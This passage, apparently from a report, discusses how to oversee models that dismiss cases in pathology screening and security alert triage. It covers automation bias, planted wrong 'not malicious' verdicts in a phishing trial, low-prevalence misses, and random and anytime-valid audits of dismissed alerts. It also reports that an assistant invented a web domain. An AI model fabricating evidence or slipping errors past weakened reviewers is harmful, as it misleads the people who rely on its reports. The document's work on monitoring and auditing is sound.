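The useful number in that study is 290, the count of abnormal X-rays the classifier cleared from a live stream. That count doesn't depend on the choice of denominator, and any organisation running a model in shadow should report its own count before calculating a percentage.

### Clearing benign biopsies

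Prostate and bowel biopsies are obvious candidates for the kind of dismissal FocalPoint did with smears, because laboratories receive many of these biopsies and a large share contain no cancer. But biopsies differ from smears in several ways that make dismissal riskier.

Disease is more common in biopsies than in routine screening smears, since a biopsy patient usually already has a symptom or an abnormal test. In the Welsh study of stomach biopsies by Aslam and colleagues, 40 of 848 cases (4.7%) were cancers, whereas about 1.3% of the routine Manchester smears came from women with disease that needed treatment. If a classifier had the same miss rate in both settings and cleared the same share of benign cases, a cleared biopsy would be nearly four times as likely as a cleared smear to come from a patient with disease. The Welsh classifier missed none of the 40 cancers, but its true miss rate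 could still be as high as 7.2%. At a cancer rate of 4.7%, a shadow run would need about 6,300 cases to collect 299 cancers.

Pathologists also report findings other than cancer. A bowel biopsy without a tumour may show inflammation or infection that explains the patient's symptoms. A classifier trained to detect cancer could correctly find none on the slide and still leave the patient without a diagnosis, so "benign" is too broad a category to dismiss. The claim would have to name the findings that validation has shown the classifier can exclude.

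For prostate biopsies, too, the unit of analysis should be the patient, since a doctor usually takes about a dozen cores from one man, often on several slides. The laboratory should count a patient as missed only if the classifier dismissed every slide that contained his cancer, and should escalate all of his slides if the classifier flags any of them. The laboratory should also check whether the missed cancers are those found in only one core.

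### Language models on slides and reports

The evidence for language models in pathology is far weaker than the evidence above. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could in principle look at a slide, read the referral note and decide whether a pathologist needs to see the case. But researchers mostly test such models by asking them questions about images. Clusmann and colleagues tested general-purpose models on slides, and Güler and colleagues tested newer ones on skin images. In both studies, the models made many mistakes even without misleading labels.

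Models trained specifically on pathology images may do much better, and general models are improving quickly. But even a very high score on answering questions would be poor evidence that a model can reliably dismiss cases, because the two tasks are so different.

Test questions often reveal part of the answer. A question about which of four tumours an image shows implies that there is a tumour. The image is also usually a small area that a person chose because it contains something worth asking about, whereas a model that clears a slide has to search the whole slide.

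The size of a slide makes that search hard. A scan at full magnification can contain billions of pixels, so software typically cuts it into thousands of tiles. If a slide has 10,000 tiles and a model wrongly calls 1% of benign tiles suspicious, an entirely benign slide would produce about 100 false alarms, and the model could dismiss almost no slides. To clear half of the benign slides, it could wrongly flag only about one benign tile in 14,000, assuming its errors were independent, so a 99% score on questions about single tiles would be far too low. Showing the model a reduced picture of the whole slide avoids this problem, but a small group of cancer cells may no longer be visible.

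Accuracy on test questions also combines misses and false alarms in one figure. Many test images come from textbooks and public collections, which the model may have seen in training. A model that answers in words gives the laboratory no score to rank slides by, so it is hard to start a staged release with the safest tenth and expand from there. The model's stated confidence is too unreliable to use instead.

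Language models are better suited to written pathology reports, because they receive the whole text. A hospital might use one to pick out the reports that a doctor must act on at once and file the rest. A wrong dismissal can mean that nobody promptly reads a report that describes a cancer. The hospital can check for such errors fairly easily by comparing the model's verdicts with the diagnoses that pathologists recorded, and by running the model in shadow while staff continue to read every report. These checks test only how the model handles reports. It receives the pathologist's words and not the tissue, so it cannot catch a cancer that the pathologist overlooked.

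## How human reviewers change when a model screens first

A shadow run measures how reviewers perform when they don't know the model's verdicts. Once those verdicts take effect, the same reviewers may judge cases differently, and the model and reviewers together can miss more real cases even if the model is no worse. In the German mammography study PRAIM, radiologists found fewer cancers per exam when they knew the software had tagged the exam as normal, which suggests such an effect. A randomised trial in security provides more direct evidence.

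### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking less carefully because a machine has already screened the item. Automation bias means giving the machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) describes how analysts who rely too much on their tools stop looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict the tools' reports.

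These habits lead to different errors. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine didn't point it out. For example, an analyst reads a model's summary of a suspicious login and doesn't check what the account did next because the summary leaves it out. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as blocking a genuine supplier because the model labelled its email as phishing. Accepting a wrong "not malicious" verdict is also an error of commission, although the result is a missed attack. Telling analysts to be sceptical of the verdict may help them resist bad advice, but it won't tell them which checks the model missed.

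### Microsoft's trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own product on 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing, and was paid based on speed and accuracy. Bono randomly assigned 52 analysts to work without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict and reasons for every email. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know an agent was involved.

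The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. To plant a miss, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached reasoning written for a similar harmless email. Every analyst got one of these and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono also told the analysts who saw the verdicts that "not malicious" was right about 95% of the time.

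| Email and verdict | Wrong decisions by analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong decisions by analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent said "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent said "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

The agent's most harmful error was calling an attack benign. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without the agent. False alarms made no clear difference. Bono stresses that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts without checking them, which is true, but dismissing an alert depends on the "benign" verdict.

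The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap. The analysts who saw verdicts received the suspected attacks first, so the planted miss was the only malicious email among their last 20, while the control group got the emails in random order. Results from the group that had the agent's order but not its verdicts could have separated the two effects, but Bono's breakdown by verdict leaves that group out.

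Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent clears, and Bono concludes that this is the right design because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. That seems too strong, since analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. Microsoft's internal tests on large samples put the agent's recall at about 80%, so it would miss one malicious email in five. Combining that figure with the trial's error rates gives a rough estimate of how many attacks each arrangement would miss:

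| Arrangement | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Software closes the cleared emails, and analysts read the rest with verdicts | 30% |
| Analysts read everything and see every verdict | 19% |
| Analysts read everything without the agent | 18% |
| Analysts read everything but see only the "malicious" verdicts | 13% |

Having people read everything with the verdicts visible is no better than leaving out the agent. The option in the last row is the best in theory but hard to achieve, because analysts would soon work out that the agent had cleared any email without a verdict.

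The first arrangement saves far more time than the others. Bono estimates that it lets analysts find 3.1 to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails. More than three quarters of the gain comes from not reading the cleared emails. A team with a long backlog might reasonably choose this arrangement, but the miss rate could be higher.

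### Over months of use

Each analyst in Microsoft's trial judged only 25 emails, which is too few to show how habits develop. Banstola and colleagues studied a longer deployment at the university security centre where analysts reused an AI assistant's drafts in over 90% of closing reports. The assistant gathers evidence and drafts a report with a verdict, and the analyst makes the final decision. From late April to the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose.

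The analysts accepted the assistant's text much more often than its judgement. They kept its verdict on 72 alerts (67%) and deleted its recommended action on 34. In all seven outright disagreements, the assistant had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, often because they had local knowledge that the assistant lacked, such as that students at a university regularly set up network tunnels.

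Banstola and colleagues take these corrections as some reassurance that the analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. One analyst also asked where a web domain came from and found that the assistant had invented it. But analysts made nearly all the changed verdicts less serious, and the only two they made more serious were on alerts the assistant had called uncertain. The paper's counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 drafts that called an alert benign.

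Those 38 alerts may all have been benign, but nobody reviewed them independently, and either careful reviewers with an accurate assistant or careless reviewers with a poor one could have produced this record. A team can't tell whether its reviewers would catch a wrong dismissal by counting how often they overrule the model. To find out, it needs to see how they handle some dismissals it knows are wrong.

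Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. Participants mostly blamed people and working conditions, including time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. One manager described analysts skipping a review because the model had been working well, then skipping it again, until the model was making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output, and others may have been reluctant to say so.

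Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed a similar drift in simulated alert triage. Participants who saw a run of correct recommendations early on often began accepting them almost automatically, while those who saw an early mistake stayed suspicious even after the system improved. The result is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and it reports that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them saw an early mistake.

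### Why people miss rare things

Reviewers can also get worse for a reason unrelated to trust. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Radiology researchers had raised the possibility earlier, but Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first clearly demonstrated it in 2005. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

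*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people distinguished them from other items about as well as when targets were common, but needed more evidence before reporting one. They therefore missed more targets, usually while raising fewer false alarms. Professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

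The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Someone who hears "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times comes to expect that nothing will be there. In some of the experiments without feedback, such as one on identifying cancerous blood cells, rarity did not significantly change people's decisions. That might seem to protect people who review dismissed alerts, since they seldom learn whether they were right.

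Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work, where they rarely learn straight away whether they were right. The comparison isn't perfect, because reading test cases differs from clinical work in other ways too.

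Most of the laboratory studies had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, a much higher rate than in a security queue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of about 200 million trials from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared and paid least attention to the rarest. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff, who worked on the study, notes that cancer may appear in about 1% of mammograms while a particular sign of it is ten times rarer. Likewise, a security team may see phishing often and still overlook a rare kind of attack.

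All of these experiments used images. Analysts read text and run searches, so the size of the effect in a security queue is uncertain.

### The two queues after a model has screened

In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, real cases made up 0.1% of the queue before the model screened it. After screening, they made up 0.8% of the escalated alerts, and only two of the 8,993 dismissed alerts were real.

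Analysts who see real cases eight times as often may become better at finding them, but studies differ on how much. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in people's decisions grew roughly in line with the percentage-point gap in how often targets appeared. The studies they analysed compared conditions 25 to 48 points apart, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.8% would change almost nothing. In the airport game, detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so an eightfold increase could matter even at very low levels. Enrichment alone didn't prevent errors in the Manchester smear trial, where people often misread abnormal cells the machine had shown them.

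People who check dismissed alerts are likely to do worse. A reviewer who reads 100 a day from this pool would see a real case about once every 45 working days. They also know that the model has already cleared every alert they read, so complacency adds to the effect of rarity. If reviewers recognise only half of the real cases they read, the team's estimate of how many the model missed will be about half the true number.

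### Skills that fade

Analysts also learn the job by handling routine alerts. The university centre that Banstola and colleagues studied employed students for one to two years, partly to train them, and gave the assistant only to people whom managers considered experienced. By the last two weeks of the study, one user told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Some of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's mistakes. Others thought the models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who rely on the model most are the least able to check it. One analyst compared the likely loss of skill to people forgetting how to read paper maps, and feared a generation of analysts who could not work without the model.

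The evidence that skills fade is thin. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Swimlane in which AI reduced repetitive work but some staff felt that their careers might suffer. This finding reflects staff's worries and doesn't measure their skills. Microsoft's trial offers an indirect clue, because analysts with less than a year's experience had recall eight to nine percentage points higher than more experienced ones. Bono suggests that this is because junior staff judge reported emails every day. If so, the skill depends more on recent practice than on years in the job, and it could fade soon after a model takes over the routine work. But this is only a correlation, and the analysts reported their own experience.

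A language model could also replace some of the lost practice. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company's model generates training material sorted by skill level and topic, and that new staff now learn much faster. An organisation could test whether this training is enough by having analysts judge a set of old alerts without the model, before deployment and every few months afterwards.

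### Deciding first and hiding the verdict

A team can ask analysts to record their own decision before they see the model's. They would then start without the model's verdict, as Bono's control group did. That group missed 17% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 46% for analysts who saw the wrong verdict. But it also wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails, compared with 14% for analysts who saw a correct verdict. Someone also still has to read every alert in full. A team could manage this extra work for a fixed share of escalated alerts and for all audits of dismissed ones.

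The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because no analyst in the trial decided first and then saw the verdict. People might abandon a correct decision once they learn the model disagrees. The software should therefore save the first decision so the team can count how often people change it and in which direction.

If an audit queue contains only dismissed alerts, reviewers can infer the model's verdict on all of them. To hide the verdict, the team can mix in escalated alerts and show both in the same format, much as cytology laboratories blind the staff who recheck smears. The team also has to remove the model's notes and any other sign of the verdict, such as a closing time seconds after the alert arrived.

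### Seeding known cases

Airport security routinely uses seeded cases. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener spots it, a message says the image was fake. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take more training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether seeding also makes people better at finding real targets.

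In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary trials had a T. Adding 50 seeded trials with a T, each followed by feedback, brought the share of trials with a T to 25%. This raised detection on the ordinary trials without raising false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the improvement came more from the apparent increase in targets than from the feedback.

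The improvement applied only to targets that resembled the seeds. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and when every seed was the same letter, they got much better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, 80% of the seeds were one letter, and eye tracking suggested that the improvement came from the order in which students searched. They looked first at items that shared features with the common seed, but looked at about as many items per display with seeds as without (16.8 compared with 16.5).

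This is a serious limitation for people who review dismissed alerts, because the real cases in that pool are the ones the model failed to recognise. Seeds copied from obvious attacks would teach reviewers to look for attacks the model already catches. The team should make widely varied seeds from past misses that audits or breaches revealed.

Seeding also takes many cases. Suppose a reviewer reads 500 dismissed alerts a week from the pool in the example, where a real case turns up about every nine weeks. Adding ten seeds a week would raise the share of real-looking cases to about 2%, still low enough for a strong low-prevalence effect. Reaching the 10% that Becker and colleagues started from would take about 56 seeds a week and add 11% to the reviewer's reading.

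Seeding the queue with known cases may not be the best use of that time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe's group had earlier tested seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms.

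Seeds are still useful for measuring reviewers' performance, even if they don't improve it. If a reviewer misses two of 20 seeds, their true miss rate on similar cases could be as high as 28%, so a team should pool results over several months before judging one person. The seeds also have to look exactly like ordinary alerts, or reviewers may learn to spot them and still overlook real attacks.

Rewarding rare finds more may also help. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

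### Limiting workload

The practitioners' accounts of time pressure and fatigue support capping the number of alerts each person reviews in a day, but experiments offer less support. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits on each trial made no significant difference to the low-prevalence effect, although tasks with short limits were often easier in other ways. Becker and colleagues note in their review of failed remedies that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect either.

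Tired reviewers may well make mistakes that these short experiments couldn't detect. But a cap doesn't make real cases more common, so it can't solve the problem for people who review dismissed alerts. A team that introduces a cap should place seeds early and late in the shift. If the reviewer catches fewer of the late seeds, the cap is too high.

### Asking for evidence instead of a label

Reviewers can't rubber-stamp a verdict if the model gives them only evidence. In the university deployment, the form of that evidence made a large difference to how often analysts used the assistant. At first it reported its lookup results as text, and analysts used it for only three alerts in over four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then had ordinary software capture a screenshot of each page the assistant consulted, so analysts could see that the model hadn't invented a result. In the last four weeks,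 analysts used the assistant for nearly half of the centre's alerts.

This shows that checkable evidence makes analysts more willing to use a model's work, but not that they make fewer mistakes with it. An analyst can see from a screenshot what a lookup returned, but not which lookups the model left out. On 12 of the 108 alerts, analysts had to identify the device, user or data involved by hand because the assistant's tools had found nothing.

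A written explanation is a weaker safeguard than a record of the searches. The false "not malicious" verdicts in Microsoft's trial came with plausible reasons, and nearly half of the analysts accepted them. Some practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed warned that sound-looking reasoning can make people trust a wrong answer more. Tone may also matter, since Malamas and Koutras found that participants accepted recommendations more readily when the system phrased them assertively.

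A safer display would list the checks that this type of alert calls for, what each one returned, and which ones came back empty or never ran. The analyst would decide from that list before seeing the model's verdict. The list has to be quick to read, because practitioners already complain, in posts Nath and colleagues analysed, about the time it takes to verify a model's work. No trial has yet compared this display with an ordinary verdict. A team could run one with a design like Bono's by planting a few wrong dismissals, randomly assigning analysts to one of the displays, and counting how many planted mistakes each group catches.

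## Sampling dismissed alerts after release

Once a model closes live alerts on its own, the organisation learns of most misses by accident, when a breach comes to light or a patient returns with symptoms. The only direct way to estimate how many real cases the model has dismissed is for people to read a random sample of the dismissed alerts. Unlike seeded cases, a random sample gives every dismissed alert a known chance of being read, including real cases of a kind nobody anticipated.

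A small sample proves little, though. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) looked for every paper that introduced a new test for language models among 1.15 million preprints. A simple text classifier, not a language model, ranked each month's papers by title and abstract and dropped roughly the lowest 85%, 980,323 in all. Wang read 200 of these and found none that belonged in the review.

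By the formula for a test with no misses, up to 1.5% of the dropped papers could have been relevant. That is about 14,600 papers, almost as many as the 14,767 the review kept, so the screening may have found nearly all the relevant papers or only about half. The sample also took 40 papers from each year, although relevant papers were far more common in recent years. Finding no relevant papers among 40 dropped ones can only rule out that more than 7.2% of that year's dropped papers were relevant. Wang does not treat the result as proof that few papers were missed.

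A language model then read the abstracts of the remaining papers. It rejected 131,525, of which Wang checked 50 and again found none that belonged, which is still consistent with about 7,600 missed papers. The model was unsure about another 25,079, and the software dropped those too. Wang checked 100 of them and found one that belonged, which suggests about 250 in that group. A triage system that closes its "undetermined" alerts takes the same kind of risk.

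### The same test in lawsuits

American lawyers already use this kind of sample in court cases. Each side has to hand over relevant documents, and keyword searches or ranking software set most of the files aside unread. Lawyers call a random check of the discarded files an elusion test. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the false omission rate. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, written for specialists in electronic evidence, explains that this share indicates how many relevant documents remain in the discard pile.

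Courts have ordered this kind of sampling. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, an August 2018 case (Innovative Driven, *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search*), the parties had agreed to use only keyword searches. The judge still required a random sample of the files that the keywords had not matched, and found the burden reasonable (e-Discovery Team, *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*).

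In *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*, a later patent dispute over neck fans, one company discarded 590,706 documents, sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant, according to the decision on FindLaw. The best estimate is that the discarded documents included about 490 relevant ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,780. If the company had handed over 5,000 relevant documents (a number chosen for illustration), its estimated recall would be about 91%, with a plausible range of 74% to 99%.

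The law firm Sidley notes that the discard pile in that case included documents that people had read and judged irrelevant, as well as those that matched no search term. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* similarly warns that, with ranking software, sampling only the discard pile can overstate recall, and it recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and irrelevant. In triage, an attack can be missed because the model dismissed it or because an analyst closed it after the model escalated it. An audit that leaves out the analysts' closures would count the second kind as neither caught nor missed.

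Lawyers often choose the sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points with 95% confidence, which takes about 385 documents. This is far too few for triage, because if 385 checks in a pool of 100,000 dismissals find no real cases, the pool could still contain about 775.

### Where to spend the checks

Suppose a model dismisses 100,000 alerts in a month, 20 of which are real, and staff can check 1,000 of the dismissals. The false omission rate is 0.02%, more than six times the 0.003% limit from the cost rule, so the audit should raise an alarm.

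If 20 of 100,000 dismissed alerts are real cases and staff review 1,000 of the dismissals, chosen uniformly at random, each real case has a 1% chance of selection. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Now suppose the staff can identify 2,000 dismissals that look suspicious, and that 12 of the 20 real cases are among them. These might be alerts where the agent's searches returned nothing, repeated runs gave different verdicts, or a second model's verdict differed from the agent's. If the staff choose 800 of their checks at random from this group, each of the 12 has a 40% chance of selection, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99%.

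To estimate the total, the staff can't simply add up what they find, because they checked the two groups at very different rates. Each miss has to count for the number of dismissals that its check represents:

estimated misses = (misses found in the suspicious group × 2,000/800) + (misses found elsewhere × 98,000/200)

Each miss found in the suspicious group counts as 2.5, and each miss found elsewhere counts as 490. These numbers, called Horvitz–Thompson weights, are the inverse of an alert's chance of selection. On average the staff would find 4.8 misses in the group and 0.016 elsewhere, so the weighted sum averages 12 + 8 = 20, the true number of misses.

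The estimate is right only on average over many audits. In about 98% of audits, the 200 checks elsewhere would find nothing, and the staff would estimate around 12 misses. In the rest, they would find one miss and estimate around 500. Of the three designs below, this one is therefore the best at finding misses but gives the least accurate estimate of how many there are.

| Design | Checks in suspicious group | Checks elsewhere | Chance of finding a miss | Standard deviation of the estimate (true total 20) | Misses elsewhere that a clean result there still allows |
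|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 20 | about 980 | 18% | 44 | 299 |
| Targeted | 800 | 200 | over 99% | 63 | 1,457 |
| Neyman allocation | 149 | 851 | 63% | 33 | 344 |

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of checks so that the estimate varies as little as possible. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

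where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is the share of its dismissals that are real cases. For the suspicious group this is 2,000 × √(0.006 × 0.994), or about 154. For the rest it is about 885, because the rest is 49 times larger even though real cases there are much rarer. The suspicious group therefore gets about 15% of the checks. Even then, a standard deviation of 33 on a true total of 20 makes one month's estimate nearly useless, and the team would have to combine many months.

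The formula depends on *p*, which the audit is meant to measure, so the team has to start with a small pilot. Suppose it checks 100 dismissals in each group and finds one miss in the suspicious group and none in the rest. If the team entered zero for the rest, the formula would allocate every further check to the suspicious group. Farahat avoids this in auditing job postings by assuming that a group with no errors in the pilot has an error rate of 3/*n*, the rule-of-three limit. Here that is 3%, which would put about 99% of the checks in the rest. A triage team that wants to find misses as well as count them should probably reserve a fixed share of checks for the suspicious group, whatever the formula gives.

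Farahat learned far more from pilots than a triage team would. The first 350 postings contained 62 misses, because about 13% of all postings were for remote jobs and the model had missed more than half of those. A pilot of that size drawn from the example pool would usually contain no misses.

If the team adds a second round of checks, it has to combine each alert's chances of selection from both rounds. An alert with a 2% chance in the first round and a 5% chance in the second had a 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% chance overall, so if it turns out to be a miss, it counts as about 14.5 misses.

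Nitarach and colleagues tested how much targeted sampling helps when the true label of every transaction is known. They kept every money-laundering transaction and every benign one that one classifier flagged as suspicious, then sampled the rest. They used the weighted sample to estimate a second classifier's overall score. The typical error was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 for uniform sampling of the benign transactions, but the 95% confidence intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide. A triage team is in a worse position because it doesn't know which cases are real and so can't keep them all.

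### Why some checks must stay uniform

People decide what counts as suspicious based on the misses they already know about. If the model starts to fail in a new way, all 20 real cases could be among the other 98,000 dismissals. The targeted design would then have a 4% chance of finding at least one, compared with 18% for uniform sampling. If nobody checked dismissals outside the suspicious group, the chance would be zero, and no weighting could correct the estimate.

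The other reason is in the table's clean-result column. If the team checks 200 alerts outside the suspicious group and finds no misses, it still can't rule out as many as 1,457 misses there. After 851 clean checks, it can't rule out as many as 344. A team that has found and fixed five misses in the suspicious group may think the audit is working well when it has hardly examined most of the pool.

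The team also needs to define the suspicious group before drawing the sample. If an analyst reads an odd-looking dismissal, finds an attack and adds the alert to the audit, the alert's chance of selection is unknown, so it has no valid weight. The analyst should report the attack and deal with it, but leave the alert out of the estimate.

### Looking every week without fooling yourself

Audits continue for as long as the model runs, so the chance of having found at least one miss grows even if the model is acceptable. Suppose the team checks 1,000 random dismissals a week and the true false omission rate is exactly 0.003%, the limit. Each weekly audit has only a 3% chance of finding a miss, but the chance of finding at least one over 52 weeks is 79%. A single miss can therefore seem like stronger evidence that the model is over the limit than it is, and a team that withdrew the model at the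 first miss would probably withdraw an acceptable one within a year.

An anytime-valid test solves this with a running score that the team may look at whenever it likes. The team chooses the limit *t* and a higher rate *a* that would clearly call for action. The score starts at 1. The software multiplies it by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *t*) after each clean check and by *a*/*t* after each miss. The team acts if the score reaches 20.

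With *t* at 0.003% and *a* at 0.03%, each miss multiplies the score by ten and each clean check lowers it by about 0.027%. If the true rate equals the limit, the average multiplier is

*t* × (*a*/*t*) + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *t*) = *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1

When the true rate equals the limit, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often it is checked. If the true rate is below the limit, the chance is lower still.

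Under these settings, one miss is never enough to act on, but two within roughly the first 6,000 checks are, as are three within about 14,500. Only uniform random checks can count toward the score, because targeted checks would find misses more often than the limit allows for.

The test guards against false alarms, but it can't detect a bad model quickly when the checks contain little information. In the example pool, where the false omission rate is more than six times the limit, the score would take at least 15,700 checks on average to reach 20. At 1,000 checks a week, that is almost four months. If an organisation can't accept running a model that bad for so long, it needs more checks, a better definition of the suspicious group, or a narrower set of alerts that the model may dismiss.

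A long clean record can also delay the alarm. After 10,000 clean checks the score has fallen to 0.07, so if the model suddenly gets worse, the score has further to rise before it triggers the alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) address this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by dividing the starting stake among many dates when the failure might have begun. The combined score keeps the same guarantee against false alarms.

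They focus mainly on a more flexible audit, in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing earlier results. In one experiment they audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the type of fact. An automated auditor that was not given the types learned to concentrate on those with low agreement, and it detected the problem with fewer checks than fixed sampling plans needed. In a simulated test, an auditor who already knew where the model failed needed only about 15 to 25 checks.

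Those failures were very common by triage standards. The experiments looked for groups that made up at least 5% of cases, with accuracy below 83% on the clinical notes. Finding one wrong dismissal in 5,000 takes far longer, however well the auditor chooses which cases to check. The approach is better suited to seeded cases, where an auditor can gather evidence quickly by varying a case that the model nearly dismissed.

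Zhou and colleagues also warn that an adaptive audit, in which the auditor looks for difficult cases, can't estimate the average miss rate, and that passing one auditor doesn't show a model would pass another. In their simulations, fixed sampling plans often cleared a model with a real weakness because they weren't sensitive enough to find it. A team can let its best analysts search the dismissed alerts freely, but it should also draw a random sample to estimate the miss rate it reports.

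### The American rule for Pap smears

Cytology laboratories have sampled their own negative results for decades. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a laboratory to review slides from at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that its staff have judged negative. The laboratory must choose the cases at random and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, so the rule combines uniform and targeted sampling. Federal guidance adds that the people screening the slides should not know which ones will be chosen. A supervisor or an experienced screener must complete the review before the laboratory reports the patient's result.

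That last requirement is the one most worth copying, because it lets the laboratory correct a missed abnormality before the patient receives a result. A security team that audits its dismissals monthly may discover an intrusion weeks after the intruder has left. Drawing the sample every few hours takes no more work than drawing it monthly.

A 10% review leaves 90% of the misses undetected. In the example pool, it would mean 10,000 checks, which would find at least one miss 88% of the time but only two of the 20 on average. The review is mainly useful for measurement. The laboratory must count each year how many negative slides the review reclassified, and compare each screener's record with the laboratory's overall record. The reviews also help set each person's daily slide limit, which cannot exceed 100 and which a supervisor reassesses at least every six months. An organisation could set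 the weekly cap on a model's dismissals in the same way, raising it only after good audits and lowering it after bad ones.

A fixed percentage is a poor way to choose the sample size, because the precision of the estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the number of cases checked. Under a 10% rule, a laboratory with 5,000 negative cases would review 500, and finding no errors would still leave an error rate of 0.6% possible. A platform that dismisses ten million posts would review a million, far more than it needs for a much more precise estimate.

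The rule's wording also leaves a gap for automated systems, because the 10% applies to cases that qualified people have interpreted as negative. Laboratories that use automated screening devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions and the other applicable requirements. If those instructions cover only slides that a person has read, nobody has to sample the slides that the machine cleared alone, as may have happened with AutoPap.

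A device's measured accuracy can also depend on review. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) describes the trials of two systems that show screeners selected parts of each slide. Laboratories in those trials rescreened at least 10% of slides, both when they used the device and when they didn't. The trials therefore measured accuracy with rescreening, and a laboratory that dropped rescreening to save money could not expect to match it.

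### Reading the sample

When real cases are rare, auditors' false alarms can greatly inflate the estimated number of misses. Suppose an auditor wrongly calls 1% of benign alerts real. Among 1,000 alerts sampled uniformly from the example pool, the auditor would report about ten false misses and, on average, 0.2 true ones. Each reported miss represents 100 in the pool, so the team would estimate about 1,000 misses when there are 20.

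A Polish study shows how large this effect can be even among leading specialists. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) linked about three million smears from the national screening programme in 2010–2013 to the cancer registry. They found 613 smears that laboratories had reported as negative from women who were diagnosed with invasive cervical cancer within 42 months. They mixed the 374 they could analyse with 866 other slides drawn at random. Three pathologists, each with 30 years of experience, read the whole set independently without knowing which slides were which. A diagnosis counted if at least two agreed.

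| Experts' verdict | Suspected misses (374) | Ordinary negative slides (830 of the 866) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Unsatisfactory | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No agreement | 8.6% | 6.4% |

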